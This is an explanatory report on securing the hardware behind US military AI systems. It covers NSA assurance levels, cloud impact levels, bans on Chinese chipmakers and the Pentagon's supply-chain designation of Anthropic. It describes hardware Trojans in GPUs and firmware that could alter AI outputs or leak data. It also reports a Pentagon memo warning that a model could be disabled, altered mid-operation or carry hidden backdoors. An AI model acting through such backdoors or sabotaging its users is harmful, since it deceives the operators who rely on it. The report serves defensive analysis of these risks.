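The bottom row shows an attack that is cheap but hard to control, and it appears only at the highest level. Suppose a factory worker makes some chips wear out early. This costs little, but the enemy cannot tell which radios will fail or when, and so cannot plan an offensive around the failures. Most systems can treat such failures as ordinary unreliability, but in a missile-warning system even a random failure could be disastrous. For attacks that are both very expensive and hard to control, the NSA recommends analyzing each LoA3 system separately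 to decide which attacks matter.

The NSA's decision to place a shutdown on a preset date at LoA3 is debatable. It treats this as an attack with little control, because nobody can change the date once the equipment is in service. But a government that intends to start a war could plan it around the shutdown.

### What the protections have to achieve

A protection must make the attack either harder or less useful than the level's limits allow. At LoA1, for instance, a programme could require people in two parts of the supply chain to approve a design change, so that a single dishonest employee could no longer make it. It could also require the chip to check a cryptographic signature that public tools cannot forge. To weaken the attacker's control, it could block the signals that might activate a hidden function.

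The NSA does not accept scrambling a design as a way to increase the attacker's work. It says that when designers have relied on scrambling, others have quickly developed the technology to undo it.

At LoA2, the NSA assumes that someone with a security clearance is already working for the enemy. A programme can no longer rely on cleared staff and secure buildings alone. Many protections therefore use two teams that check each other's work. The remaining attacks should require either several well-placed accomplices or the resources of a country.

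These levels do not measure how well a chip protects confidential information. The FPGA guides leave theft of the design to other rules, and Rambus reports that the new ASIC guide also mostly treats confidentiality separately. A chip could therefore meet the requirements for its level and still need other protection against leaks.

### Three AI systems

The NSA has not published ratings for AI systems. The three below are invented, to show how a programme might apply the criteria:

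| AI system | If it stops | If it gives wrong answers | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply forecasting | Planners go back to records and spreadsheets | Some units run short of spare parts | LoA1 |
| Target recommendation | Analysts search the images themselves, more slowly | Forces attack civilians or their own side | LoA2 |
| Missile warning | The government loses time to respond to an attack | A false alarm provokes a war, or a real attack goes unnoticed | LoA3 |

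These levels depend on how people use the systems. If an army dismissed its image analysts because the AI was faster, target recommendation would lose its backup and might belong at LoA3. Supply forecasting would also need a higher level if its errors could leave a whole fleet without fuel at the start of a war. The AI model and the GPUs could be the same in all three systems, so a buyer cannot rate a GPU without knowing how it will be used.

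Next, suppose the missile-warning system runs on one server. Its designers might first rate the components by what would happen if each one stopped working:

| Component | Effect if it stops | Level from the table | Level after the connection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Total mission failure | LoA3 | LoA3 |
| Management controller | Partial, because the server keeps running without remote control | LoA2 | LoA3 |
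| One of two network cards | Partial, because the other card takes over | LoA2 | LoA3 |
| Front-panel light controller | Negligible | LoA1 | LoA3 |

The management controller rises to LoA3 because it can change start-up settings and install firmware. Each network card can write to the server's memory, so an enemy who controlled either one might be able to alter the warnings. The controller for the lights can't do any of these things, but in this imaginary server it shares a bus with the management controller, so it also has to be LoA3 unless a filter separates the two. Most of a server's parts connect to one another somehow, so the whole server usually ends up at the highest level that any of its parts needs.

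A data centre can have the same problem on a larger scale. If an army saved money by running all three AI systems on one group of connected servers, the supply-forecasting machines would also have to meet LoA3. Johnson's slides suggest otherwise, because they cap the level of a system's components at the system's own level. Treating all the connected servers as part of the missile-warning system is a sensible way to reconcile the two rules.

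Keeping the systems apart would probably be cheaper. The NSA's glossary does not define a filter, but the purpose of the connection rule suggests that a good one must stop a compromised forecasting server from influencing the missile warnings. A device that let data flow out of the missile-warning system but not into it would do this. The filter would have to be LoA3, because an enemy who subverted it could reopen the connection.

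An IOMMU limits each device's access to the server's memory, but it is a weaker filter for this purpose because a compromised management controller may be able to turn it off.

### The first guide for ASICs

The NSA released its LoA1 guide for ASICs, together with the catalogue of threats to them, on 25 August 2026. It plans ASIC guides for LoA2 and LoA3. It had already published FPGA guides for all three levels between December 2022 and June 2023. If the imaginary aircraft's flight controls used an ASIC, the designers would know from the 2022 report what kinds of attack LoA2 covers, but they would have no ASIC guide for that level. They could ask a JFAC laboratory for advice.

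According to Rambus, the guide keeps the Pentagon's rule on accredited suppliers. If accredited suppliers do not carry out every step, the programme should add checks on the work done elsewhere, such as limits on who may change the design, a plan for testing it, and conditions that each design file must meet before the team accepts it. The guide offers several protections against each threat, and the programme chooses among them after studying its own situation.

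The guide includes wafer manufacturing among the possible points of attack, whereas FPGA programmes have to consider attacks inside an authorised factory only at LoA2 and above. One plausible reason is that an ASIC's foundry may know who ordered the chip, and so can target an attack more precisely.

### What a GPU buyer can take from the scheme

The scheme covers chips with custom or configurable functions. A buyer of ready-made GPUs can rate the system and work out how much depends on the GPU, but cannot look up the matching protections. In 2022 the NSA listed three future guides for off-the-shelf parts, one for each level, but its public list still included none of them after the August 2026 additions.

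Restricted guidance may exist, since JFAC has a website that only people with a Pentagon access card can open. The wider industry still seems to want something similar. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) describes a meeting that January where participants listed tiered assurance and guidance for AI hardware among their priorities.

Smaller companies have had the same question for years. Soon after the scheme appeared, a reader of Schneier's blog described working for a company that built repair equipment for the Air Force and Navy. Some of it used a ready-made Siemens controller, and the reader asked how the controller would rate under the scheme. A guide for off-the-shelf parts could have answered the question.

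A GPU buyer can follow some of the advice in the NSA's LoA1 guide for FPGAs, such as using authorised distributors, checking public lists of known flaws, and protecting the parts in storage and transit. Other advice is harder to follow. The NSA recommends caution with newly released devices, because researchers have had little time to find their flaws, but AI developers often want the newest GPU available. The NSA also tells programmes to verify for themselves any supplier's claim to have dealt with a threat, which a GPU buyer can seldom do without the chip's design.

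The ASIC guide is not a good substitute either, because it is written for programmes that commissioned the chip and can check its requirements and design files. It also largely leaves out the type of package that large GPUs use.

The closest parallel is an attack on the design of a whole FPGA family at its maker. Like a GPU, an FPGA family is sold to many customers, and the military buyer has no control over its design. At LoA2, the only protection the NSA lists against this attack is "Engage JFAC". The NSA also asks LoA1 programmes to report which FPGAs they use, although those programmes do not have to guard against the attack.

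GPUs may need a similar arrangement. A government laboratory could examine each widely used model once, with help from its maker, and share the results with every programme that buys it. No single programme is likely to have the money, or the influence over Nvidia, to do this. The NSA already expects that programmes at LoA2 and LoA3 may need such evaluations for each family of custom chips.

The Pentagon has also considered relying more on chip makers' own evidence. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* quotes a congressional committee that described this approach in 2022 as "quantifiable assurance". The Pentagon would work with leading chip companies to measure the safeguards they already use to protect customers' designs, and turn those safeguards into standards. Such evidence could show that a foundry makes it difficult for one dishonest employee to alter a chip. It would be much less convincing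 if the foundry itself, or a government with power over it, were the attacker.

Until better guidance appears, the rating can at least help a buyer decide where to use a GPU. At LoA1, careful buying and ordinary commercial security may well be enough, since the NSA says programmes should normally be able to reach that level for custom chips using only commercial technology. At LoA2, the buyer should probably also check the GPU's results independently and keep people who can do the work without the GPU.

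A buyer would probably struggle to justify relying on a GPU alone for an LoA3 task such as missile warning. The designers could instead rely on simpler custom chips that meet LoA3 for the final decision and use the GPU only for advice. The GPU could then drop to LoA2 if losing its advice were acceptable and a filter prevented the GPU from affecting the rest of the system.

### When attacks get cheaper

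The scheme counts published academic research as public technology, so a new paper can suddenly make an attack easier. A chip that met the LoA1 requirements last year might not meet them today, even though the chip itself is unchanged. A critic could reasonably object that no programme can track every relevant paper and open-source tool.

The equipment for an attack can become much cheaper, as it did for the attack on server memory by Chuang and colleagues. The labour needed can also fall. Suppose a protection raises the work needed for an attack to eight person-years, which is above the LoA1 limit of six. If better software reduces that work by 30%, the attack takes 5.6 person-years and the protection is no longer enough.

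However, publication does not automatically move an attack to a lower level, because the attack must also meet the other four conditions. In 2013, Becker and colleagues published a method for hiding a Trojan in a chip's dopants. To use it, an enemy still has to get the change into a factory's production and make sure the altered chips reach the right target.

The NSA also strongly recommends that each programme decide in advance which events should lead to a new review. Its examples include a change in the threat, a newly discovered flaw, a new supplier and an update to the design software. If the review finds a danger, the programme should add protections to maintain the chip's level of assurance. If no such event occurs, the chip keeps its current level.

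This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it relies on programmes noticing what has changed. The NSA's guides can also fall behind. Its public list shows a May 2024 update of the LoA1 guide for FPGAs, while the LoA2 and LoA3 guides still date from 2023. A programme that follows the guides without checking newer research may have an outdated idea of what attackers can do.

Adding protections later is much harder with an ASIC than with an FPGA, because an ASIC's circuitry is fixed at manufacture. If an ASIC will be in service for 30 years, its designers would be wise to include some protections from the next level up.

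## How AI workloads are sorted by secrecy and by risk

The NSA's levels of assurance apply to individual custom chips. The Pentagon uses three other labels to decide where a whole AI workload (a model, its data and the computers it needs) may run. These labels describe how secret the information is and how much harm a failure would do, but they don't certify the chips.

| Label | What it rates | What it requires of the hardware | What it does not cover |
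|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Harm from a leak | An approved building and network | Harm from wrong answers or a shutdown |
| Cloud impact level | Sensitivity of the data a cloud service may hold | More separation from other customers at higher levels | Whether a chip contains a backdoor |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Harm from leaks, alterations and lost service | Security measures to match each rating | Whether those measures would stop an attack through a chip's maker |

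### Classification

The US government has three main levels of classified information: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The level depends on how badly a leak would harm national security. All other information is unclassified, but some of it, such as many aircraft maintenance records, still needs protection. The government calls this controlled unclassified information.

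Classification mainly determines where the hardware is kept and who can access it. A server that handles Secret data must be in an approved building, on a network separate from the internet, and its administrators need security clearances. This makes it harder for a backdoor to send data out and for an outsider to tamper with the server after delivery. But a classification level does not show whether anyone has checked the GPUs for a Trojan.

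AI may soon help assign these labels. The Pentagon is starting a pilot programme that will use AI to manage classification, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). If a compromised server made such a system mark a Secret document as unclassified, staff might send it out themselves, so the attacker would not need a hidden connection to extract it.

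### Cloud impact levels

The Pentagon rents much of its computing from cloud companies. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, decides what information each cloud service may hold. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) has four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because an earlier revision dropped 1 and 3:

| Level | Information | Who shares the service |
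|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public, or unclassified with low sensitivity | Anyone, including ordinary businesses |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified | Mostly governments and their contractors |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified data from national security systems | Federal agencies and their contractors, or the Pentagon alone |
| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | The same, on equipment used for nothing else |

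Pentagon officials also refer to Impact Level 7, which Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes as supporting "highly restricted data". DISA's guide has no level 7 and leaves everything above Secret to other policies, so outsiders cannot use it to learn what level 7 requires of the hardware.

A higher level means more sensitive data, but not necessarily worse consequences if the system fails. DISA uses the same phrase, "serious adverse effect", for the harm from a leak at levels 4, 5 and 6.

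At level 6, the provider has to keep all the equipment separate from its other services. This protects against other customers, who could otherwise try something like the Rowhammer attack on a shared GPU. But DISA expects the equipment to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial service. The Secret version probably uses the same models of GPU, network card and management controller, so a backdoor built into every unit of one of those models would be in both services.

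Separation could even make a targeted attack easier. If the provider orders equipment specifically for its Secret-level service, someone in the supply chain might learn which units to tamper with.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

National security systems also receive three ratings, each low, moderate or high. Confidentiality covers harm from leaks, integrity covers unauthorised changes, and availability covers losing the system when people need it. Buyers fear that a backdoor could cause any of these harms. Instruction 1253 explains how to assign the ratings. It comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), a group of senior officials that sets rules for these systems.

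Secrecy is a poor guide to the other two harms, as two invented systems show. An unclassified model reads vibration data from an army's helicopters and decides which ones need inspection before they fly. A Top Secret model summarises intercepted messages for analysts, who then read the originals. They might receive these ratings:

| | Helicopter maintenance model | Message summariser |
|---|---|---|
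| Classification | Unclassified, but controlled | Top Secret |
| Confidentiality | Moderate | High |
| Integrity | High | Low |
| Availability | High | Low |

Suppose a backdoor in the maintenance server flagged 300 helicopters for inspection on the first day of a war. If each inspection took eight hours, the army's 20 crews, working around the clock, would need five days to finish. The attacker would have grounded much of the fleet without stealing any secrets. If the model instead cleared a helicopter with a cracked gearbox, people could die.

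If the summariser left out an important sentence, an analyst would probably find it in the original message. A backdoor in the summariser's hardware could still leak the messages. If analysts stopped reading the originals, the summariser would need a higher integrity rating.

Civilian agencies usually use only the highest of the three ratings. Both systems would therefore be rated "high", which hides the difference between them. The ratings stay separate for national security systems, which allows 27 combinations.

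The cloud levels don't match these ratings well. Level 4 services have to meet only a moderate standard for integrity, while levels 5 and 6 require a high one. Judged only by the sensitivity of its data, the maintenance model could run at level 4, although its errors could ground a fleet. A Secret version of the summariser would go to level 6 and get stronger integrity protection, even though it needs that protection less than the maintenance model does. DISA tells customers whose systems have higher needs to write extra requirements into the contract or use a Pentagon facility that meets the high standard. The army could also choose a level 5 service for the maintenance model.

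Availability gets even less attention, since impact levels from 4 up do not specify an availability rating. DISA checks a service only against the basic availability requirements of FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for assessing cloud services, and the result does not prevent approval. A buyer worried about a shutdown has to compare providers itself and put its availability requirements in the contract.

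### From request to approval

Suppose the US Army wants to run the maintenance model on a commercial cloud. The approval takes two main decisions, one about the cloud service and one about the Army's use of it:

1. The Army office that wants the model, which DISA calls the mission owner, rates the system for confidentiality, integrity and availability and chooses the impact level that fits best.
2. The office looks for a service in DISA's catalogue with approval at that level. If it finds none, part of the Pentagon has to sponsor a new one.
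3. An accredited private company assesses the new service's security. DISA's own assessors check the report.
4. DISA's authorising official decides whether to grant the service a provisional authorisation, which lets different parts of the Pentagon consider using it.
5. The Army's authorising official examines the remaining risks and decides whether to sign an authority to operate for the maintenance system itself.

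At Level 6, if the provider keeps the equipment in its own building, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also has to clear the building, and it reviews the security assessment with DISA.

The Army office may also have to decide whether the model is part of a national security system, because such systems require level 5 or higher. The legal definition includes systems critical to military missions but excludes routine logistics software. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the definition covers a model that manages repairs but can also ground a fleet.

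Hardware origin comes up mainly in the third step. Microsoft quotes a 2014 Pentagon memo that made FedRAMP the minimum for all the department's cloud services. FedRAMP takes its requirements from a catalogue of security controls by NIST, the US standards institute. The catalogue's fifth revision added a separate group of supply-chain controls, and DISA gave existing services at levels 5 and 6 until the end of 2025 to adopt that revision.

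NIST's standard set of controls for high-impact systems includes a supply-chain risk plan, measures against counterfeits and inspection of equipment for tampering. It leaves out the control on provenance, which requires records of where each component came from. An agency that wants those records has to add the control itself, unless the CNSS has already done so. The assessor mostly checks that the provider has suitable procedures and follows them, which could expose careless purchasing but not a few extra transistors in a GPU.

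By the fifth step, the Army official is relying heavily on other people's work. The servers are on the provider's side of the system, so the Army inherits both the provider's protections and its remaining risks. That side may include several companies. DISA gives the example of one company's software running on a second company's cloud in a third company's data centre, and requires all three to comply.

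If the Army official considers a risk unacceptable, DISA still allows the mission owner to add its own protection or ask the provider to add one. For the maintenance model, the mission owner could run a sample of the vibration data on a second make of accelerator and keep mechanics who can read the data without AI. The official could also ask which GPUs and firmware versions the provider uses, preferably before the Army signs the contract.

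DISA describes a provisional authorisation as "an acknowledgement of risk". An official who signs one accepts the remaining risk based on the available evidence, which may include little about the chips.

### Which AI services run at which level

The public record is clearest for unclassified work. In August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI website for staff, which already had Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for level 5. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing.

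| Service | Level | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | 5 | In use by the end of August 2026 |
| ChatGPT and Grok on the Maven targeting and intelligence system | Classified, exact level not given | In use by September 2026 |
| AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6 and 7 | Companies have agreed to provide it |
| Anthropic's Claude | Classified, exact level not given | About 90% of the work moved to other models by September 2026 |

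The agreements with the eight companies date from May 2026. The Pentagon, which has called itself the War Department since September 2025, did not list in its announcement which models were already running at levels 6 and 7. The figures on Claude come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael expected to finish moving the classified workloads off Anthropic by the end of September.

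Michael also called the Pentagon's earlier dependence on a single model a mistake. Having several models helps if one company falls behind or leaves, but it protects against bad hardware only if the models run on different chips. The Pentagon's announcement of the agreements does not name the chips. Level 5 clearance for ChatGPT is evidence that the service meets DISA's security requirements for sensitive unclassified data, but not that anyone has inspected the accelerators.

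### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Three recent sets of rules could bring more attention to hardware, but all of them leave the details to later documents.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued on 12 June, reorganises how national security systems are secured. It replaces directives from 1990 and 2022 and makes NIST's standards the minimum unless the CNSS decides otherwise. It also makes the NSA's director the "National Manager" for these systems, who can issue emergency orders when a serious threat appears.

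If someone found a backdoor in a popular GPU, the director could use that power to order agencies to disconnect the machines that contain it, but the agencies would first have to find them. NSPM-12 requires each agency to update a list of its national security systems every year, but the list need include little more than a count of systems. A list of the chips in each system would be much more useful in such an emergency.

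NSPM-12 puts the NSA's director in charge of a technical centre that evaluates and certifies the security of these systems. The centre could evaluate GPUs for every agency, although NSPM-12 does not mention them. The memorandum does not require chips to come from any particular country or factory.

A week earlier, President Trump had issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It defines the "AI technology stack" as everything needed to develop and use AI, including chips, servers, accelerators, storage and networks. It defines AI security as protection across this whole stack, from design to use.

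NSPM-11 orders intelligence and defence leaders to write baseline AI security practices, which by the memorandum's own definition should cover chips. A second order requires standard methods for testing AI systems, including ways to keep checking high-security systems after they enter service. This order does not refer to the stack, so it is less clear that the methods must cover hardware. Tests of a model's answers alone could satisfy it, but they would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. The memorandum also bars arrangements that would let a company disable an AI system the military depends on.

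Congress had already passed a related law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), archived in AGORA, a public collection of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering, theft and supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts. Security should be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, and the strictest requirements should provide protection similar to that of national security systems. According to Lawfare, the standards will become conditions of all relevant contracts.

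Section 1513 is unclear about whether it covers chips. Its definition of covered technology lists source code, model weights, training methods, data and evaluation software, along with "all associated components". The Pentagon could reasonably apply that phrase to accelerators, but a contractor could argue that Congress meant software. The requirements apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a Pentagon agreement. A cloud company with such an agreement would have to comply, while a foundry that only made its GPUs would probably be affected only through the cloud company's purchasing terms. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of more security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

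AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* summarises a requirement for a Pentagon-wide AI security policy, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* reproduces a requirement for a team to develop a standard way to assess AI models.

Most of the relevant deadlines have now passed:

| Due in 2026 | Task | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Update Congress on the AI security framework | Section 1513 |
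| 31 August | Report on AI threats and security measures | Section 1512 |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | NSPM-11 |
| 10 September | Review the policy on cloud hosting of national security systems | NSPM-12 |
| 3 October | Submit baseline AI security practices and test methods | NSPM-11 |
| 10 October | Ask cloud providers for recommended secure settings | NSPM-12 |

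As of early December 2026, no public source appears to confirm that officials met any of these deadlines. They may have met them without any public sign, because White House officials review the security practices and test methods before publication, and some of the methods may be classified. Section 1513 sets a deadline only for the update to Congress, not for the framework itself. A company bidding for a Pentagon AI contract therefore knows that stricter rules are coming, but not whether they will require evidence about its accelerators.

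### The British approach

Britain has three classification levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Most government work is Official, including much that the United States would call controlled unclassified information. Until it simplified its classifications in 2014, Britain also had impact levels from 0 to 6, and officials could give a system different levels for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In its guidance, the government still tells departments to consider integrity and availability, but the classification label is mainly about secrecy, as in the United States.

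The two countries differ more in how they approve systems. In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence began replacing formal accreditation, in which a specialist approved a system's security, with an approach called Secure by Design. Project leaders are now responsible for security throughout a project's life, and one of the approach's principles is managing suppliers.

This helps with AI servers, because firmware updates can introduce a backdoor long after the first approval. The American system also requires continued monitoring, but it gives a separate official the power to refuse permission at the start. A British project leader under pressure to deliver may find it harder to reject a convenient supplier. Neither country appears to have published a method for deciding whether an AI accelerator is free of backdoors.

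### Judging hardware by its label

A buyer cannot infer from any of these labels that an AI system's hardware is safe for a task. Suppose a cloud company buys two identical racks and puts one in its level 2 service and the other in its level 6 service, which has guards, cleared administrators and a separate network. If the GPU's designer had added a payload that altered results on a certain date, both racks would give the same wrong answers that day.

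A defender of the system could fairly reply that officials never meant these labels to certify chips, and that the protections they require still reduce the danger. Level 6 protects well against many attackers who do not control the hardware's maker, but it helps least against a dishonest designer or foundry.

The integrity and availability ratings are the most useful for deciding how much evidence to demand about the hardware, because they show how much harm a wrong answer or a shutdown would do. For the helicopter model, a high integrity rating would justify paying for independent checks of the GPU's results, and a high availability rating would justify keeping a manual alternative. The message summariser would need these measures less urgently, but its high confidentiality rating would justify strict limits on outgoing data.

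The Pentagon has limited power to obtain better evidence on its own because, as Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, observes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, national security agencies run AI on infrastructure they do not own. But they are large customers and can refuse to buy without certain information. Before signing an authority to operate, an official could require the provider to list the accelerator models and firmware versions, supply attestation reports and delivery inspection records, and describe any independent checks of the results. This would not rule out a Trojan in the silicon, but the official would know which claims about the hardware were backed by evidence rather than only the maker's word.

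## Excluding suppliers by nationality or by designation

An official who cannot get evidence about a chip can still refuse to buy from its maker. American law provides two main ways to exclude a supplier. Congress can ban named companies, as it has done with three Chinese chipmakers, or a senior official can designate a company a supply-chain risk. Neither requires proof that a product contains a backdoor.

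### The ban on three Chinese chipmakers

Section 5949 of the 2023 defence law names SMIC, a foundry; CXMT, which makes DRAM, a computer's working memory; and YMTC, which makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics containing chips that these companies or their affiliates designed, made or supplied. Officials can add other companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but they had added none when the legal blog Inside Government Contracts reviewed the ban in early 2026.

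On 17 February 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, proposed a way to apply the ban. Its proposal, *Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), has two parts. Part A forbids agencies to buy a product that contains a banned chip. Part B applies only to national security systems and also covers a product that uses another product containing a banned chip. In the FAR Council's example, an agency could not buy a ground station that controls a drone containing such a chip.

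The proposal applies to purchases of any price, including off-the-shelf products. It also covers commercial computing and telecommunications services, so a cloud company that sold AI computing to the Army would have to check its servers. It leaves out most other commercial services, such as hotel rooms.

Public comments closed on 20 April, and the FAR Council does not appear to have published a final rule by early December 2026. The law itself sets the starting date, so JD Supra's *Proposed FAR Rule on Semiconductors* advises contractors to start reviewing their suppliers before the final rule is published.

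The main precedent is Section 889 of the 2019 defence law, which bans federal purchases of certain telecommunications and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. It also stops agencies from hiring contractors that rely on such equipment, even for work unrelated to the contract. Section 5949 has no blanket ban on contractors' own use, according to the National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*.

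### What a contractor has to find out

Before bidding, a contractor would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into who made the chips in its products. It could start with its own records, suppliers' websites and a list of banned companies that the Commerce Department plans to publish. If these sources were not enough, it would have to ask its suppliers to investigate and certify the result. Section 889's rules do not require contractors to pass the inquiry down to their suppliers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026).

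The contractor would then certify that its offer contains no banned chips apart from any it discloses. It could rely on a supplier's certificate unless it had reason to doubt what the certificate said. It would not have to get an outside audit or give the government a parts list.

A contractor that later found or suspected a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it. The law allows up to 60 days, but the FAR Council argues that the government needs to know sooner. A contractor that reported on time would be safe from civil liability if another company made the product. If the contractor made or assembled the product itself, it would also have to show that it had tried thoroughly to find and remove such chips.

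### One memory chip in an AI server

Suppose CXMT makes a $3 memory chip. A distributor sells it to a board maker, which solders it next to a management controller. A server maker buys the board, and a contractor offers the finished server to the Army. The chip holds the programs that the controller is running, and the controller can take over the server.

The contractor knows the server maker but has probably never heard of the distributor. If each of the four companies between CXMT and the Army passed on correct information 95% of the time, the Army would get the right answer only about 81% of the time. These errors could all be honest mistakes. For example, the board maker might have switched to a cheaper memory chip halfway through production and forgotten to update its records.

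If everyone did identify the chip correctly, the result would depend on when and how the Army bought the server:

| Situation | Result under the proposed rule |
|---|---|
| The Army buys the server in November 2027 | It can keep the server and go on using the same chip as a spare part |
| The Army buys the same server in March 2028 | The ban applies unless the government grants an exception or waiver |
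| Nobody sells a suitable server without the chip | The government can allow the purchase until 23 December 2028 |
| A missile-warning server has no banned chip but uses a storage unit that does | The Army cannot buy the server, because of Part B |
| Officials add another memory maker to the list after the Army signs a contract | The contract continues, unless a later change adds that company's chips |

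After 2028, an agency could still get a waiver for up to two years at a time. Its head would have to find that no compliant product was available at a reasonable price and that the waiver was unlikely to endanger critical national security interests. The defence secretary and a few other senior officials could also grant waivers when they considered them critical to national security.

Section 5949 would not affect the server's most valuable chips, because it does not name TSMC or Nvidia's memory suppliers. Two of those suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, have memory factories in China, but the ban depends on which company made a chip, not where. It also does not restrict who assembles the server or writes its firmware.

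### Origin as a proxy for trust

The best argument for banning a company is that it costs far less than inspecting its chips. The FAR Council estimates that the rule would cost the government and its suppliers $530 million in the first year and $1.86 billion over ten years. That is less than the maximum value of the Pentagon's ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries, and the rule would cover the whole federal government. By contrast, fully inspecting even one modern GPU is not yet practical.

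The true cost could be higher. The FAR Council says it has "limited visibility" into how many products companies would have to change. The law firm Wiley warns in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* that some products would need a redesign. Just reading and understanding the rule would cost companies an estimated $193.6 million in the first year.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, supported the ban in its comment on the proposal. It argues that the Chinese government can compel companies to help its intelligence services, and describes ties between all three chipmakers and China's military. CXMT, for instance, advertises its memory in China as "military-grade". The foundation also warns that China could use its control of simple chips to pressure the United States, and cites a forecast that Chinese companies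 will make nearly 40% of these chips within a decade.

This is good evidence that China would have the motive and the means to use these companies. But the comment gives no example of a backdoor in a chip from any of them. Its case about supply is stronger, because China has already restricted exports of rare earths to put pressure on other governments. A buyer worried mainly about shortages has reason to avoid these companies even if none of their chips has a backdoor.

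A company's nationality is a weak guide to whether its products contain backdoors. Crypto AG was Swiss, but the CIA and West German intelligence owned it. The exploding pagers carried a Taiwanese brand. Neither Section 889 nor Section 5949 names Zbtlink, whose routers were also sold under an American label. A spy service that wants to reach a cautious buyer has good reason to work through a supplier the buyer trusts.

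A supplier's origin shows which government can give orders to its managers. This matters most for attacks that need the company's cooperation, such as a backdoor in the original design. It matters much less if the attacker is a hacker with a stolen signing key or someone who intercepts a shipment. Its usefulness also depends on the buyer. An American chip may be a sensible choice for the US Navy, but other countries know that the NSA has worked with American manufacturers, and China limits its own purchases of American chips.

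Tracing chips through many suppliers is the other main difficulty. The FAR Council received 18 comments on an early version of the rule in 2024. Some pointed out that a banned part can enter a product at almost every stage of manufacture. Others wanted purchasing officials to decide case by case when to apply the ban. Even the Foundation for Defense of Democracies recommended giving priority to the products most likely to be compromised.

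The FAR Council could ask for parts lists and independent checks for national security systems, and accept suppliers' certificates for everything else. That seems sensible, since a memory chip in an office printer matters less than one beside a server's management controller.

### The power to designate a supplier

An official who designates a supplier can act much faster than Congress, and can base the decision on secret intelligence. The Pentagon used two laws against the AI company Anthropic in March 2026. The code of federal law lists them as Sections 3252 and 4713:

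| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A law of 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Purchases covered | National security systems | Information and communications technology more broadly |
| Company's right to respond first | None in the law itself | Notice and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
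| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

Under Section 3252, a supply-chain risk exists if an adversary could sabotage a system, or maliciously add an "unwanted function" to it, to spy on or disrupt it. This definition describes a hardware backdoor almost exactly. Congress was worried at the time about attacks through the global electronics industry. In 2012, the Pentagon's instructions attributed the risk to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

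Under both laws, an official must decide in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The official must also inform Congress. A company can ask a court to decide whether the official followed these steps, had enough evidence and respected the Constitution. But the company may have trouble rebutting the evidence, because the government can keep some of it secret.

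### The Anthropic case

Anthropic supplies an AI model, Claude, not hardware, but its case is the most important test yet of how far these laws reach. Its contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, and the next day the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would have the company designated.

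In a four-page memo explaining its reasons, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. It also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled against the designation under Section 3252. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) relies heavily on evidence that the government did not dispute. After delivering a model, Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses it, change it or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it. The limits on use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

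By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. It now argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that officials had illegally punished it for criticising the government. She noted that the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract and an official wrote that the two sides were "very close". Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply the model.

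Hegseth had also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Lin pointed out that Section 3252 does not give Hegseth that power over work unrelated to national security systems.

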